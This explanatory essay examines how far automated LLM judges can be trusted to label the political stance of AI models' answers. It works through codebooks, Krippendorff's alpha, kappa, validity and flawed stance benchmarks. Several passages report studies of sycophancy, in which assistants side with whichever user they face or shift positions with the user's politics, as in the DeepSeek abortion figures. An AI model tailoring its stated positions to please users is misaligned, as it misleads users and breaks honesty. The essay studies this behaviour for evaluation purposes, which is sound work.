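# How reliable are automated stance and position judgments in evaluations of AI models?

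## How an automated judge assigns a position to a model's answer

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about abortion, immigration and taxes for hundreds of millions of people. Researchers and the companies that build the models want to know which positions the answers express and whether they stay the same when the wording or the user changes. So they ask a model many questions and sort the answers by position.

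Few research teams can pay people to read every answer. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) gave 636,000 writing requests to each of eight models and sampled five answers per request, or more than three million answers per model. Software therefore sorts the answers, and that software is now usually a second language model, called the judge. The judge reads an answer, applies written instructions and returns a label or a score. A person who does the same job is called a coder. The instructions are called the codebook, which for a judge is its prompt or rubric.

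### Stance and target

A stance is the position a text takes towards a target: for, against, or neither. The target is an issue, claim, person or policy that the researcher chooses in advance, and the text need not mention it. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate among the Republicans, from which a reader can infer a stance against Donald Trump. The stance also depends on how the target is worded, so a tweet in favour of legal abortion counts as "against" when the target is the pro-life movement.

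Stance differs from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two posts, one sad that Hillary Clinton lost the presidential race and one happy that Trump won it. The sad post has a negative tone but favours Clinton. The paper labels the happy post as favourable to Clinton too, which must be a slip, and shows that even experts can mislabel the stance of a single line. Bhattacharya and colleagues also distinguish stance, which is public, from attitude, which is a private evaluation. An automated judge receives only text, so its label describes the text and does not establish whether anything in the model corresponds to an opinion.

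Stance also does not depend on factual correctness. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still take a side, for instance by dwelling on the costs of a policy and skipping its benefits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias even when the individual facts are right. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a study of six assistants, Timoneda (2026) instructs the judges not to rate answers as correct or incorrect. Timoneda considers correctness later, when comparing the scores with a standard. The standard is 10 out of 10 on climate change, because of the scientific consensus, and anything from 4 to 6 on abortion.

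The label "neither" can mean that a text expresses a neutral view or that it gives no clue to any view. Mohammad and colleagues gave their coders separate options for these, but merged them after finding that under 1% of tweets were truly neutral. Merging them does little harm with tweets, but it is riskier with AI assistants, which often produce balanced text and also produce refusals, in which the model declines to take a position.

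### From question to score

The evaluation starts with a question or request that raises the target. Röttger and colleagues took templates from real chats ("write a blog about") and filled in issues such as AI regulation. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, instead had another model play a user who talks with the assistant for five turns. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave the same two models template-based requests and more natural ones. The models' leanings differed systematically between the two types, most visibly where the request was supposed to be neutral, so some of what a study reports as a model's position may come from the prompt.

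The model then writes its answer. Generation involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers, and careful studies sample several.

Next the judge receives the answer with instructions that name the target, define the labels and settle awkward cases. The researcher also decides how much of the conversation to include. Timoneda's judges saw only the answer, which worked until the scripted users pressed for a straight reply and some assistants answered in one word. A "Yes" to the question of whether Nazism was evil is hard to interpret without the question. On a scale of condemnation from 0 to 10, one judge often gave it a 5 and the other a 0. Timoneda noticed this and rescored the same short replies by rule, which raised the average for Google's Gemma after the users' final push from 5.26 to 10.00.

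The judge returns a label, a number, or both, one after the other. Timoneda's judges first decide whether the answer takes a position, then place the answer on the scale. Nogueira and colleagues also require the judge to cite evidence from the answer and give a short reason, so readers can check the verdict. Finally, a script combines the labels into a score for the model.

### Three kinds of scorer

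The oldest method avoids the need for judgment by asking the model to choose from fixed answers. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice. A script searches the model's reply for one of the options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option.

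Matching an answer to a fixed option leaves little room for scoring error, but models often don't choose an option unless told to. When Röttger and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, four OpenAI models together produced one valid choice in 248 attempts. Researchers still use the method because it takes little compute. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to millions of responses, concedes that the fixed format loses much of the reasoning, and argues that free text on that scale would be computationally impractical.

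A stance classifier, by contrast, can process free text. Researchers train it for this one task on examples that people have labelled. Mohammad and colleagues used 2,914 tweets on five targets to train a classifier, which learned, among other things, which sequences of words and letters go with which label. A similar tool, the inference classifier, takes an answer and a statement such as "Rents should be capped" and classifies the answer as implying or contradicting the statement. In the remaining two of the twelve Political Compass studies, models could write more freely, and classifiers sorted their replies into "agree" and "disagree". A two-way classifier has no label for a balanced answer. A classifier trained on five targets is also not much help with the 212 issues in *IssueBench*.

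A general language model with a prompt avoids both problems, because the researcher can change the target or add a category by editing a few lines of the prompt. Röttger and colleagues switched to this method within their 2024 paper when they had two models write opinion pieces on the Political Compass statements. The pieces had no answer options to match, so GPT-4 labelled each one as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. This is a strong argument for using free text, which a person or model then has to read and classify. Developers have also adopted this approach. OpenAI's evaluation uses a GPT-5 model as grader because, OpenAI argues, multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use.

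### Scores built from labels

Average lean is the simplest summary. The researcher turns each label into a number and takes the mean. *IssueBench* has a version that needs only three groups:

lean = (answers in favour − answers against) ÷ all answers

The lean runs from −1 to +1. If 50 of 100 answers favour a policy, 20 oppose it and 30 do neither, the lean is +0.30. But very different behaviours can produce the same mean. Timoneda describes three systems that could all average 5 out of 10 on abortion. The first refuses every question, and refusals are commonly scored at the midpoint. The second gives everyone the same balanced view. The third tells liberals that abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should not.

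A model's majority stance on an issue is the label that at least half of its answers share, if there is one. Whether there is one depends partly on how finely the codebook divides opinion. *IssueBench* has separate labels for answers that are "only" and "mostly" in favour. A model with 40% of its answers under each of these labels has no majority stance, although 80% of its answers are favourable.

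A flip is a change of label between two answers that should express the same position, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons that contain one. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues found such contradictions on 23 of the 62 statements, or 37%. They tried ten wordings per statement, and one differing answer among the ten was enough for a contradiction. Counting pairs of answers for such a statement would give flips in 9 of 45 comparisons, or 20%, so evaluators need to state whether they count statements or pairs.

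The researcher also has to decide whether a move from "for" to "neither" is a flip. Nogueira and colleagues test each topic with three users: one who is undecided, one who agrees with the claim and one who disagrees. If the model endorses the claim twice and stays neutral or refuses once, they class it as leaning towards agreement. They call a model a "sycophant" only if it sides with both the user who agrees and the user who disagrees.

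To measure even-handedness, a researcher asks the model for the same help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for rent caps and an essay against them, and the judge compares the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses this design, with the judge checking whether the answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes a forceful essay for each side can score very well, even though either essay alone takes a strong stance.

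### One answer, three labels

Suppose the target is "The government should cap rents", and an assistant replies with this made-up answer:

> As an AI, I don't take sides on this. Opponents argue that rent caps discourage building. Supporters reply that a cap keeps families in their homes and gives them time to plan, and several housing researchers think a moderate cap that exempts new buildings could do this at little cost.

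Models often say they have no opinion and then argue a position or several in the same reply. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies that had failed to pick an option on the Political Compass Test. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, yet 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only 6 refused to answer.

A judge that follows its instructions could label the rent answer in several ways:

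| Codebook | What decides the label | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, 2024 | Clear agreement or disagreement; all else goes together | Neither |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Whether the answer engages with both sides and endorses one | Neutral |
| Röttger and colleagues, *IssueBench* | The balance of favourable and unfavourable content | Mostly in favour, or neutral |
| Timoneda | Whether the assistant presents a view as its own | Refusal |

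Timoneda's test is whether an answer presents a view as the model's own. The rent answer attributes every view to somebody else, so it counts as a refusal, no matter how much space it gives supporters. If it had opened with "I honestly think both camps have a point", it would count as a middle position. Mohammad and colleagues used the opposite rule for tweets, counting a text as support even if it only repeated someone else's favourable view. Both rules are defensible. Timoneda's suits a study of what an assistant will commit to, but the balance of content matters more for a reader who skips the disclaimer and absorbs the arguments.

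This choice can largely determine the result. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers on rent caps. Four clearly oppose them and score 2 out of 10, and six resemble the answer above. If the judge reads those six as mildly favourable and gives each a 7, the average is 5.0 and the assistant looks like a centrist. If it reads them as neutral and gives each a 5, the average is 3.8. If it calls them refusals and the researcher excludes refusals, the average is 2.0 and the assistant looks like a firm opponent.

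In Timoneda's data, DeepSeek's model refused 76% of the time on abortion. Among the answers that did take a position, the score rose by 1.53 points for each step from a conservative towards a liberal user. Scoring refusals at 5 shrinks that rise to 0.36, which makes it look as if the user's politics barely affect the model's answers, though they strongly affect the positions it does take.

One question for any study of this kind is whether another coder would give the same label. In *Clash of Languages (2026)*, a study of political neutrality across prompting languages, judges from different companies applied the same rubric to paired requests. The OpenAI judge counted any substantive text as compliance, even when the model had declined the actual request, but the Gemini judge did not. In a hand check of 12 disagreements, the Gemini judge's label fit the rubric in 11.

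A label may also not mean what the study says it means. Two judges could agree that the rent answer is "mostly in favour" without settling whether the assistant supports rent caps or has only given their supporters more space. Nogueira and colleagues write of the opinions a model "actually holds", whereas Röttger and colleagues, in 2024, deliberately wrote of opinions "manifested in" models.

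## What content analysis requires of a coder

Communication researchers sorted editorials, speeches and news reports by position long before language models could. Their method, content analysis, turns texts into data by having people apply written rules, and over several decades researchers have developed a theory of when to trust the results. Hayes and Krippendorff's (2007) basic worry in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* is that labels may reflect the quirks of the people who assigned them rather than the texts. When a model assigns the labels, they may reflect the model's quirks, and not all of the theory applies unchanged.

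### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, devised the measure of agreement now most used in the field. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, he distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that a coder gives a text the same label when coding it again. Reproducibility means that different coders, working independently with the same codebook, give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a standard people already trust.

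The made-up rent answer from the previous section disclaims any opinion and then gives supporters of rent caps most of the space. A coder who calls it "mostly in favour" on Monday and again on Friday is stable. If a second coder with the same instructions calls it "neutral", the label isn't reproducible, even if both coders feel sure. Testing whether either label is accurate would require knowing the right one.

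That is why Hayes and Krippendorff put reproducibility first, although accuracy would be stronger evidence. If correct labels for the texts already existed, nobody would need to code them, except perhaps a small subsample as a check. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, goes further and argues that nobody can compare data with a reality that no one has observed, so agreement among observers is all that anyone can measure. Even if one rejects that argument, there is a practical difficulty, because the correct stance of an essay on abortion isn't written down anywhere. A study's "gold standard" is often the majority vote of a few coders, and comparing a judge with that vote is closer to a test of reproducibility than to a test of accuracy.

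Stability is the easiest kind of reliability to test but also the weakest, because a coder who consistently misunderstands the codebook will repeat the same mistakes. A test of reproducibility also catches instability, because coders whose own judgments change from one occasion to the next won't agree with each other.

### Which agreement counts

Agreement is evidence only if the coders had a fair chance to disagree, so Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions on both the coders and the texts. The coders must follow common instructions and work without contact with each other, and they should be ordinary enough that another team could find similar people. The texts must be independent of one another and should be a random sample, or close to one, of the texts whose labels are in question.

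Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of agreement measures, note that Krippendorff also recommends using at least three coders and finishing the codebook before coding starts. They add that researchers commonly break the rules by adding instructions as awkward cases turn up, hiring long-term collaborators as coders, or letting coders discuss hard texts and vote. These practices raise agreement, but the agreement then comes partly from the conversation, and another team that has only the codebook may not be able to reproduce it.

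The sampling condition is easy to break in an evaluation of AI models. Good agreement on tweets about Donald Trump is weak evidence of good agreement on long, balanced answers from an assistant, and a sample of one assistant's answers doesn't establish reliability for five others. Checking only the difficult cases also breaks the condition. *Clash of Languages* checked only disputed answers by hand, so its check can't show how often either judge is right overall.

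Texts that are not independent are also a problem. Five answers to the same prompt, or five turns of one conversation, may be near-copies, so 500 such texts can contain much less evidence than 500 independent ones.

The number of texts needed depends on the rarest label. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that each label should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each give a label to 10% of the texts would agree on it by chance in 1% of them, so five chance agreements would require 500 texts. The requirement is lower with four equally common labels, for which ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives a minimum of 139 codings to test whether agreement reaches the usual threshold of 0.800.

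### Alpha, worked through

Suppose two coders label ten answers about rent caps. They agree that five are "for" and three are "against", and they split on the remaining two. They agree on 80% of the answers, which sounds good, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. Following the method in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, the calculation goes like this:

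1. Pool all the labels. Ten answers and two coders make 20 labels. The five agreed "for" answers supply ten "for" labels and the two splits supply one each, so there are 12 "for" and 8 "against".
2. Find Do. The coders disagreed on 2 of 10 answers, so Do = 0.20.
3. Find De. Draw two labels at random from the pool, without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is 2 × (12 ÷ 20) × (8 ÷ 19), or about 0.505.
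4. Divide and subtract. Alpha = 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.60.

The coders' alpha of about 0.6 means that they avoided about 60% of the disagreement that shuffled labels would have produced. An alpha of 1 means no disagreement, 0 means the labels bear no relation to the texts, and a negative value means the coders disagreed more than chance would predict.

If the same coders label ten answers from an assistant that nearly always favours rent caps, and they agree that eight are "for" and split on the other two, agreement is still 80%. But the pooled labels are now 18 "for" and 2 "against", so De falls to 0.19 and alpha is −0.06.

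Artstein and Poesio defend this score, which may look absurdly harsh for two coders who agreed eight times out of ten. They define reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, so in a lopsided set the test is whether coders can agree on the rare category. Each "against" label here came from one coder alone, so the two never agreed on that category. Someone who labeled every answer "for" without reading it would have agreed with them just as well. Real political audits also find high agreement alongside low chance-corrected scores.

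### Percent agreement, correlation and kappa

Percent agreement, the simplest alternative, goes up when a codebook has fewer labels. Two coders who guess evenly between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. A study can therefore raise its agreement by merging "neutral" with "refusal", even if the coding is no better. Chance agreement also rises when most texts belong to one category. Artstein and Poesio describe a set in which 95% of the items do. Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly below chance.

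A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which they can do without ever being equal. Suppose one judge scores three answers 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the judges never give the same answer the same score, and the version of alpha for numerical scores is 0.55. This difference is serious for a study that reports an assistant's average position, because the average is 4 with the first judge and 6 with the second, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

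Cohen's kappa is closer to alpha. It applies to two coders and also corrects for chance, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each coder used each label instead of from the pooled labels. In the first ten-answer example, if one coder said "for" on both of the disputed answers, that coder used "for" seven times and the other five, and kappa is 0.60. If each coder said "for" on one of them, both used it six times and kappa is 0.58. Alpha is the same in both cases. Kappa is therefore slightly higher when one coder uses "for" more often than the other, although that difference is a form of unreliability. Krippendorff's 1992 paper calls kappa a hybrid because it measures agreement when its value is near 1 but only association when its value is near 0.

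Artstein and Poesio see some merit in kappa, because a "buy" recommendation deserves more trust when an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst agree on it than when two like-minded analysts do. But they prefer alpha for testing whether labels are reproducible. Krippendorff has a stake in the dispute, but his argument for alpha is sound here, since an evaluation of political positions needs to detect a judge's lean towards one side. Artstein and Poesio also find that the two measures rarely differ by much in practice and that the gap shrinks as coders are added, so a reader who finds kappa reported instead of alpha has little reason to worry.

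### Near misses and opposite labels

Stance labels often form a scale, so some disagreements are worse than others. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example close to a stance task. Five coders read a total of 40 newspaper articles about a politician challenging an incumbent, and rated whether each article made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts as equally bad (the nominal version), and 0.76 if a mismatch counts for more the further apart the ratings are (the ordinal version). About 95% of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, and none was between "sure loser" and "likely winner".

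Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what the study does with the labels. If it reports an average lean, confusing "only in favour" with "mostly in favour" has little effect, and the ordinal figure is fair. If it reports majority stances or counts flips, any change of label can alter the result, so the nominal figure is more relevant. A paper that counts flips but reports only the ordinal alpha overstates how reliable its labels are for that purpose.

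Refusals don't fit on the scale, and scoring them at the midpoint would distort alpha, as it distorted the results in Timoneda's audit. It seems better to test whether coders can tell refusals from positions, and then test separately how well they place the positions.

### How much agreement is enough

By convention, content analysts rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability fell below that level. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff first proposed the 0.667 cutoff very cautiously, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

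Other fields are more lenient. Many medical researchers use a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as "substantial" agreement. The two coders with an alpha of 0.60 would meet that standard, even though content analysts would discard their data. Artstein and Poesio concede that deciding what level of agreement is adequate remains "little more than a black art".

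Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether reliability meets a threshold. In the newspaper example, the alpha of 0.76 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a chance of about 95% that the true value was below 0.800, and about 1% that it was below 0.700. With ten answers and two coders, as in the rent example, a calculated alpha of 0.60 is very little evidence of whether the true value meets a threshold.

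Sample size also affects how much unreliability a study can tolerate. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by Geiss in which fairly weak reliability was sometimes good enough in a large sample, whereas subtle patterns in small samples required high agreement. Evaluations with millions of answers benefit from their size in this way only if the coding errors are random, which is doubtful when the coder is a machine.

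### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

Validity is the question of whether labels measure what the study says they measure. Methodologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for it.

Face validity, the least demanding kind, requires only that the labels look right to an informed reader. If a judge marks the rent answer as "strongly against", anyone who reads the answer will see that the label is wrong. The test is crude, but it takes little effort and makes someone read the answers.

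A measure has content validity if it covers all the parts of the thing it is supposed to measure. A score for "stance on immigration" based only on questions about border enforcement leaves out asylum, work visas and citizenship. Similarly, a codebook that counts only explicit endorsements will miss answers that favor one side through their choice of facts, so its results can't support a claim about slant in general.

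Convergent validity means that the labels agree with a different measure of the same thing. If a judge finds that an assistant's essays favour rent caps, the assistant should also tend to choose "agree" on questionnaire items that support them. When the results conflict, at least one of the two methods isn't measuring a general position.

Predictive validity is the degree to which labels forecast the behaviour they should forecast. If a judge labels one assistant as much more in favour of rent caps than another, the first should recommend a "yes" vote more often when users later ask both about a local referendum on capping rents. If it doesn't, the labels may describe little more than essay style.

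High agreement does not guarantee any of this. If a codebook told coders to count the sentences for each side and label the answer by the majority, any two careful coders would reach an alpha close to 1. The rent answer has one sentence for opponents and one for supporters, so both coders would call it neutral, even though the supporters' sentence is nearly five times as long and cites researchers. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give matching but false accounts.

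Baden and colleagues dispute the usual view that coders must be able to agree on labels for those labels to be valid. When coders disagree, researchers tend to tighten the instructions until the disagreement goes away, and Baden and colleagues argue that this can misrepresent the text. Some texts contain too few clues to settle their meaning, and others support several meanings at once. In other cases the meaning is plain but fits more than one of the available categories. Baden and colleagues call such splits between coders "valid disagreement" if the splits can be replicated.

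The rent answer could well be an example. Suppose that 60 out of 100 coders call it "mostly in favour" and 40 call it "neutral", and a second hundred split in about the same way. Alpha treats all of this disagreement as error, but the split looks like a fact about the answer, and an evaluator might want to report it because real users will presumably split over the answer too.

This is a good objection to forcing a single label on every text, but it doesn't justify accepting a low alpha. A researcher who attributes the low alpha to ambiguous answers has to show that other coders split the same way, which takes far more than two or three coders per answer. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell whether the answers are ambiguous or the codebook is unclear.

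### When the coder is a machine

Running a judge twice on the same answers tests only its stability. With the randomness turned down, a judge may repeat nearly every label, including its mistakes, so one that labels every refusal as opposition would easily pass. A good result shows only that little noise arises when the model generates its verdict. A poor result is still useful, because a judge whose labels change between runs can't be reproducible.

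Using two different models is better, but they may not count as independent coders. Krippendorff warns in the ATLAS.ti guide that choosing coders who are close acquaintances inflates agreement. Two models may have learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to the codebook. This is an argument by analogy, and only experiments can show how many errors particular models share. Judges from different companies can disagree, as those in *Clash of Languages* did.

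Reproducibility in the narrow sense may even be easier with machines. Another laboratory can use the same two models and prompt and should get nearly the same labels, for as long as the companies keep those models available. But Krippendorff also asks for coders who represent the abilities of the people who will rely on the data. For political evaluations, those are mostly human readers, who need to know whether the judge model uses "mostly in favour" as they would. Agreement between two models doesn't show this, so at least some of the coders should be people.

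A researcher can also reword the judge's prompt without changing its meaning and see which labels change. This check has no close equivalent for human coders. They react to wording too, but they can't unlearn one version of a codebook before trying another, whereas a model can start afresh with each version.

Some researchers have looked for shortcuts in classical test theory, the statistics of educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three measures that need neither correct labels nor a second scorer. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which is high when students who get one exam question right also tend to get the others right. When KR-20 is applied to an LLM judge, the answers being judged take the place of the students, a checklist takes the place of the exam, and the judge does the marking. Because there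 is only one judge, the data cannot separate the effects of the judge's errors from those of the checklist's makeup.

Zhu demonstrated this with 210 short answers to science questions, each built to contain some points from a ten-item checklist and lack others, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the checklist verdicts, nearly always because it credited an answer with a point that wasn't there. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Since a perfect judge would have scored almost the same, the low value is not evidence that this judge performed badly.

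The near match was partly a coincidence, as Zhu acknowledges. KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 if the judge's errors had been independent, but the errors were clustered, which raised it. Repeated mistakes can therefore make a judge look more consistent. The choice of answers affects KR-20 more. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

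The other two measures don't give the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, although they look as if they do. At pass marks from four to seven points, the judge's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. The phi-lambda index was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and only 0.54 to 0.68 for an error-free scorer, because it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. The Livingston–Lewis estimate for the error-free scorer was 0.75 to 0.85. This method estimates whether a pass would still be a pass with a different selection of checklist items, which is reasonable to ask about an exam but doesn't measure how accurate the scorer is.

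Zhu's figures come from one judge scoring artificial science answers, and they don't show how often judges mislabel stance. But the argument also applies to stance, because it rests on how the measures are designed. Suppose a judge checks answers from five assistants against ten yes-or-no signs of political slant. If the assistants barely differ, KR-20 may be close to zero even if the judge makes no mistakes. Zhu concludes that researchers need correct labels or some variation in the scorer, such as reworded prompts, to learn about the judge. Stance rarely comes with correct labels, so evaluators usually have to rely on human coders and rewording.

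Alpha requires a second coder and isn't one of Zhu's three measures, but it also depends on the mix of texts, which is why it fell from 0.60 to −0.06 in the rent example. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because their reliability figure also depends on how much the scored samples vary. A study that reports alpha should also report the share of each label.

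### Judging a coder by the conclusions

Reidsma and Carletta argue that researchers should ask how disagreement affects their results rather than apply a fixed threshold. They base this on a simulation in which they created 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate coders of varying quality, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

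When the simulated coders made random errors, the network still performed well, even at low values of kappa. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because errors in the test labels made some correct answers count as mistakes. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could come out too high. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the pattern in the data was very strong, but it could happen above 0.8 when the pattern was weak, in data that most of the field would have accepted without question.

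The same thing can happen to a political score. A judge might mislabel ten of 100 answers that are evenly split for and against a policy. The average lean stays at 0 if five errors go in each direction, but it becomes +0.20 if all ten turn "against" into "for". Alpha between this judge and a coder who makes no mistakes is 0.80 in both cases.

Artstein and Poesio object that a machine may learn to reproduce labels that don't describe anything real, so coders still have to show acceptable agreement. That seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than one might expect, since Krippendorff also recommended experiments on how unreliable data affect the conclusions. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) supplements alpha with separate measures of the two kinds of disagreement. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement between annotators, likewise warns that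 a single coefficient can hide differences between coders and between easy and difficult items.

The kind of error an automated judge makes probably matters more than the number of errors. Baden and colleagues remark that misclassification by computational tools is "never unstructured". If they are right, a large sample offers little protection, because averaging over three million answers removes random errors but not a consistent bias towards one side. One simple check is to compare how often the judge and the human coders use each label, separately for every assistant and topic. A judge that applies the label "for" too often to every assistant's answers may still rank the assistants correctly. If it does so for only one assistant, it can make assistants that hold the same position appear to differ politically.

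## Tests on labelled stance benchmarks

Computer scientists usually test stance software on a benchmark, a shared collection of texts that people have already labelled, and score it by how closely its labels match theirs. But software can match people's labels for the wrong reasons, most obviously when it ignores the target of the stance. Several groups have tested for this, mostly with software that is now out of date. Their experiments still show that a good benchmark score can be weak evidence that software judges stance well.

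Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For the label "against", F1 combines the share of the software's "against" labels that are correct with the share of opposed texts that the software labels "against". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Tone and stance in the 2016 tweets

Mohammad and colleagues labelled tweets for their stance towards one of five targets: atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or legal abortion. The tweets became the benchmark for the SemEval-2016 competition, and researchers still use them. A few months after the stance labelling, crowd workers labelled the tone of the same tweets without seeing the target. With both sets of labels, Mohammad and colleagues could measure how well tone alone predicts stance.

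Mohammad and colleagues converted the human tone labels into stances. For each target, they counted positive tweets as "for" and negative ones as "against", or the reverse, whichever scored better. Even with perfect knowledge of tone and a rule picked in hindsight, the average F1 for "for" and "against" was only 0.57. Giving every tweet the most common stance for its target scored 0.65. The best of the 19 competing teams scored 0.68, and Mohammad and colleagues' own classifier scored 0.70.

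The small margin over blind guessing is partly due to how the scores are averaged. Most tweets about climate are in favour and most tweets about the other targets are against, so knowing the target makes the stance easier to guess. When the five targets are scored separately and then averaged, guessing falls to 0.40, while judging by tone scores 0.53 and the best classifier scores 0.59.

Most of the difficulty was in connecting an opinion to the target. The classifier scored 0.75 when a tweet's opinion was about the target itself, but only 0.43 when it was about something else, as in the tweet that praises Jeb Bush and implies a stance on Donald Trump. About a third of the tweets are indirect in this way. A similar classifier for tone scored 0.79 on both groups, so the indirect tweets aren't harder to read in general.

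That classifier is now obsolete, but the benchmark is still in use, and its tweets are easier to classify than unfiltered text. Mohammad and colleagues kept a tweet only if at least 60% of the annotators agreed on its stance, which removed 28% of the instances. They also found many of the tweets by searching for partisan hashtags such as #GOHILLARY, and then deleted those hashtags from the text.

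### Classifiers that never saw the target

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, tried leaving out the target. They mainly used WT–WT ("Will-They-Won't-They"), a set of 51,284 tweets about five company mergers, four in health care and the fifth Disney's purchase of Fox. Experts had labelled whether each tweet suggests that a merger will go through ("support") or fail ("refute"), only comments on it, or is unrelated. One tweet reports that analysts think the Aetna–Humana deal is still probable and the Anthem–Cigna deal unlikely, so it supports the first and refutes the second.

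Kaushal and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One version received the tweet and the target, and the other received only the tweet. They trained both on three of the four health mergers, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this for each merger. Both versions averaged 0.72, compared with a human score of 0.74. On two of the mergers, the tweet-only version scored slightly above the human score.

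Other benchmarks gave similar results:

| Test | Macro F1 without the target | Macro F1 with the target |
|---|---|---|
| WT–WT, health mergers | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| WT–WT, Disney–Fox | 0.347 | 0.433 |
| SemEval-2016 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| RumourEval 2019 (replies to rumours) | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Tweets on encryption | 0.778 | 0.755 |
| tWT–WT (the rebuilt set), health mergers | 0.264 | 0.510 |
| tWT–WT, Disney–Fox | 0.163 | 0.365 |

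A classifier can do this because particular words go with particular labels. In the health tweets, "block" appears in 22% of those that refute a merger and "billion" in 26% of those that support one. In the rumour benchmark, over 75% of the replies labelled as queries contain a question mark, compared with 11% of the rest. Tone is another cue. Kaushal and colleagues ran a sentiment model over the WT–WT tweets and found clearly different averages for "support" and "refute". (The published figures make the supportive tweets the more negative ones, so they may be the wrong way round.)

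These shortcuts work because the benchmarks almost never pair one text with two targets. Only 2% of the WT–WT tweets have labels for different targets, and none of the SemEval tweets do. Kaushal and colleagues therefore built a new set, tWT–WT, from the old one:

1. For each merger they added its negation as a target. A tweet that supports the merger refutes the negation, and the reverse, so the same words and tone now go with both labels.
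2. If a tweet was relevant to a merger and had only that one target, they paired it with a different merger and labelled the new pair "unrelated". Words such as "block" then turn up under "unrelated" too.
3. They gave a random half of the comments and three-quarters of the unrelated pairs a copy with the negated target and the same label. Otherwise a negated target would itself have been a sign of "support" or "refute".

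The resulting dataset has 111,596 pairs of tweet and target. Without the target, BERT scored 0.26, against 0.22 for random guessing. A low score was unavoidable, because the right answer for the same tweet now depends on the target. More tellingly, BERT reached only 0.51 with the target, even though Kaushal and colleagues had retrained it on the new pairs. TAN, a system with a mechanism for attending to the target, scored 0.26.

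The drop from 0.72 to 0.51 probably overstates how much of the old score came from shortcuts. Negation is itself difficult, and nobody had measured how well people do on the new pairs. But these results make it hard to treat 0.72 as evidence of near-human understanding of stance.

### Texts that don't need the target

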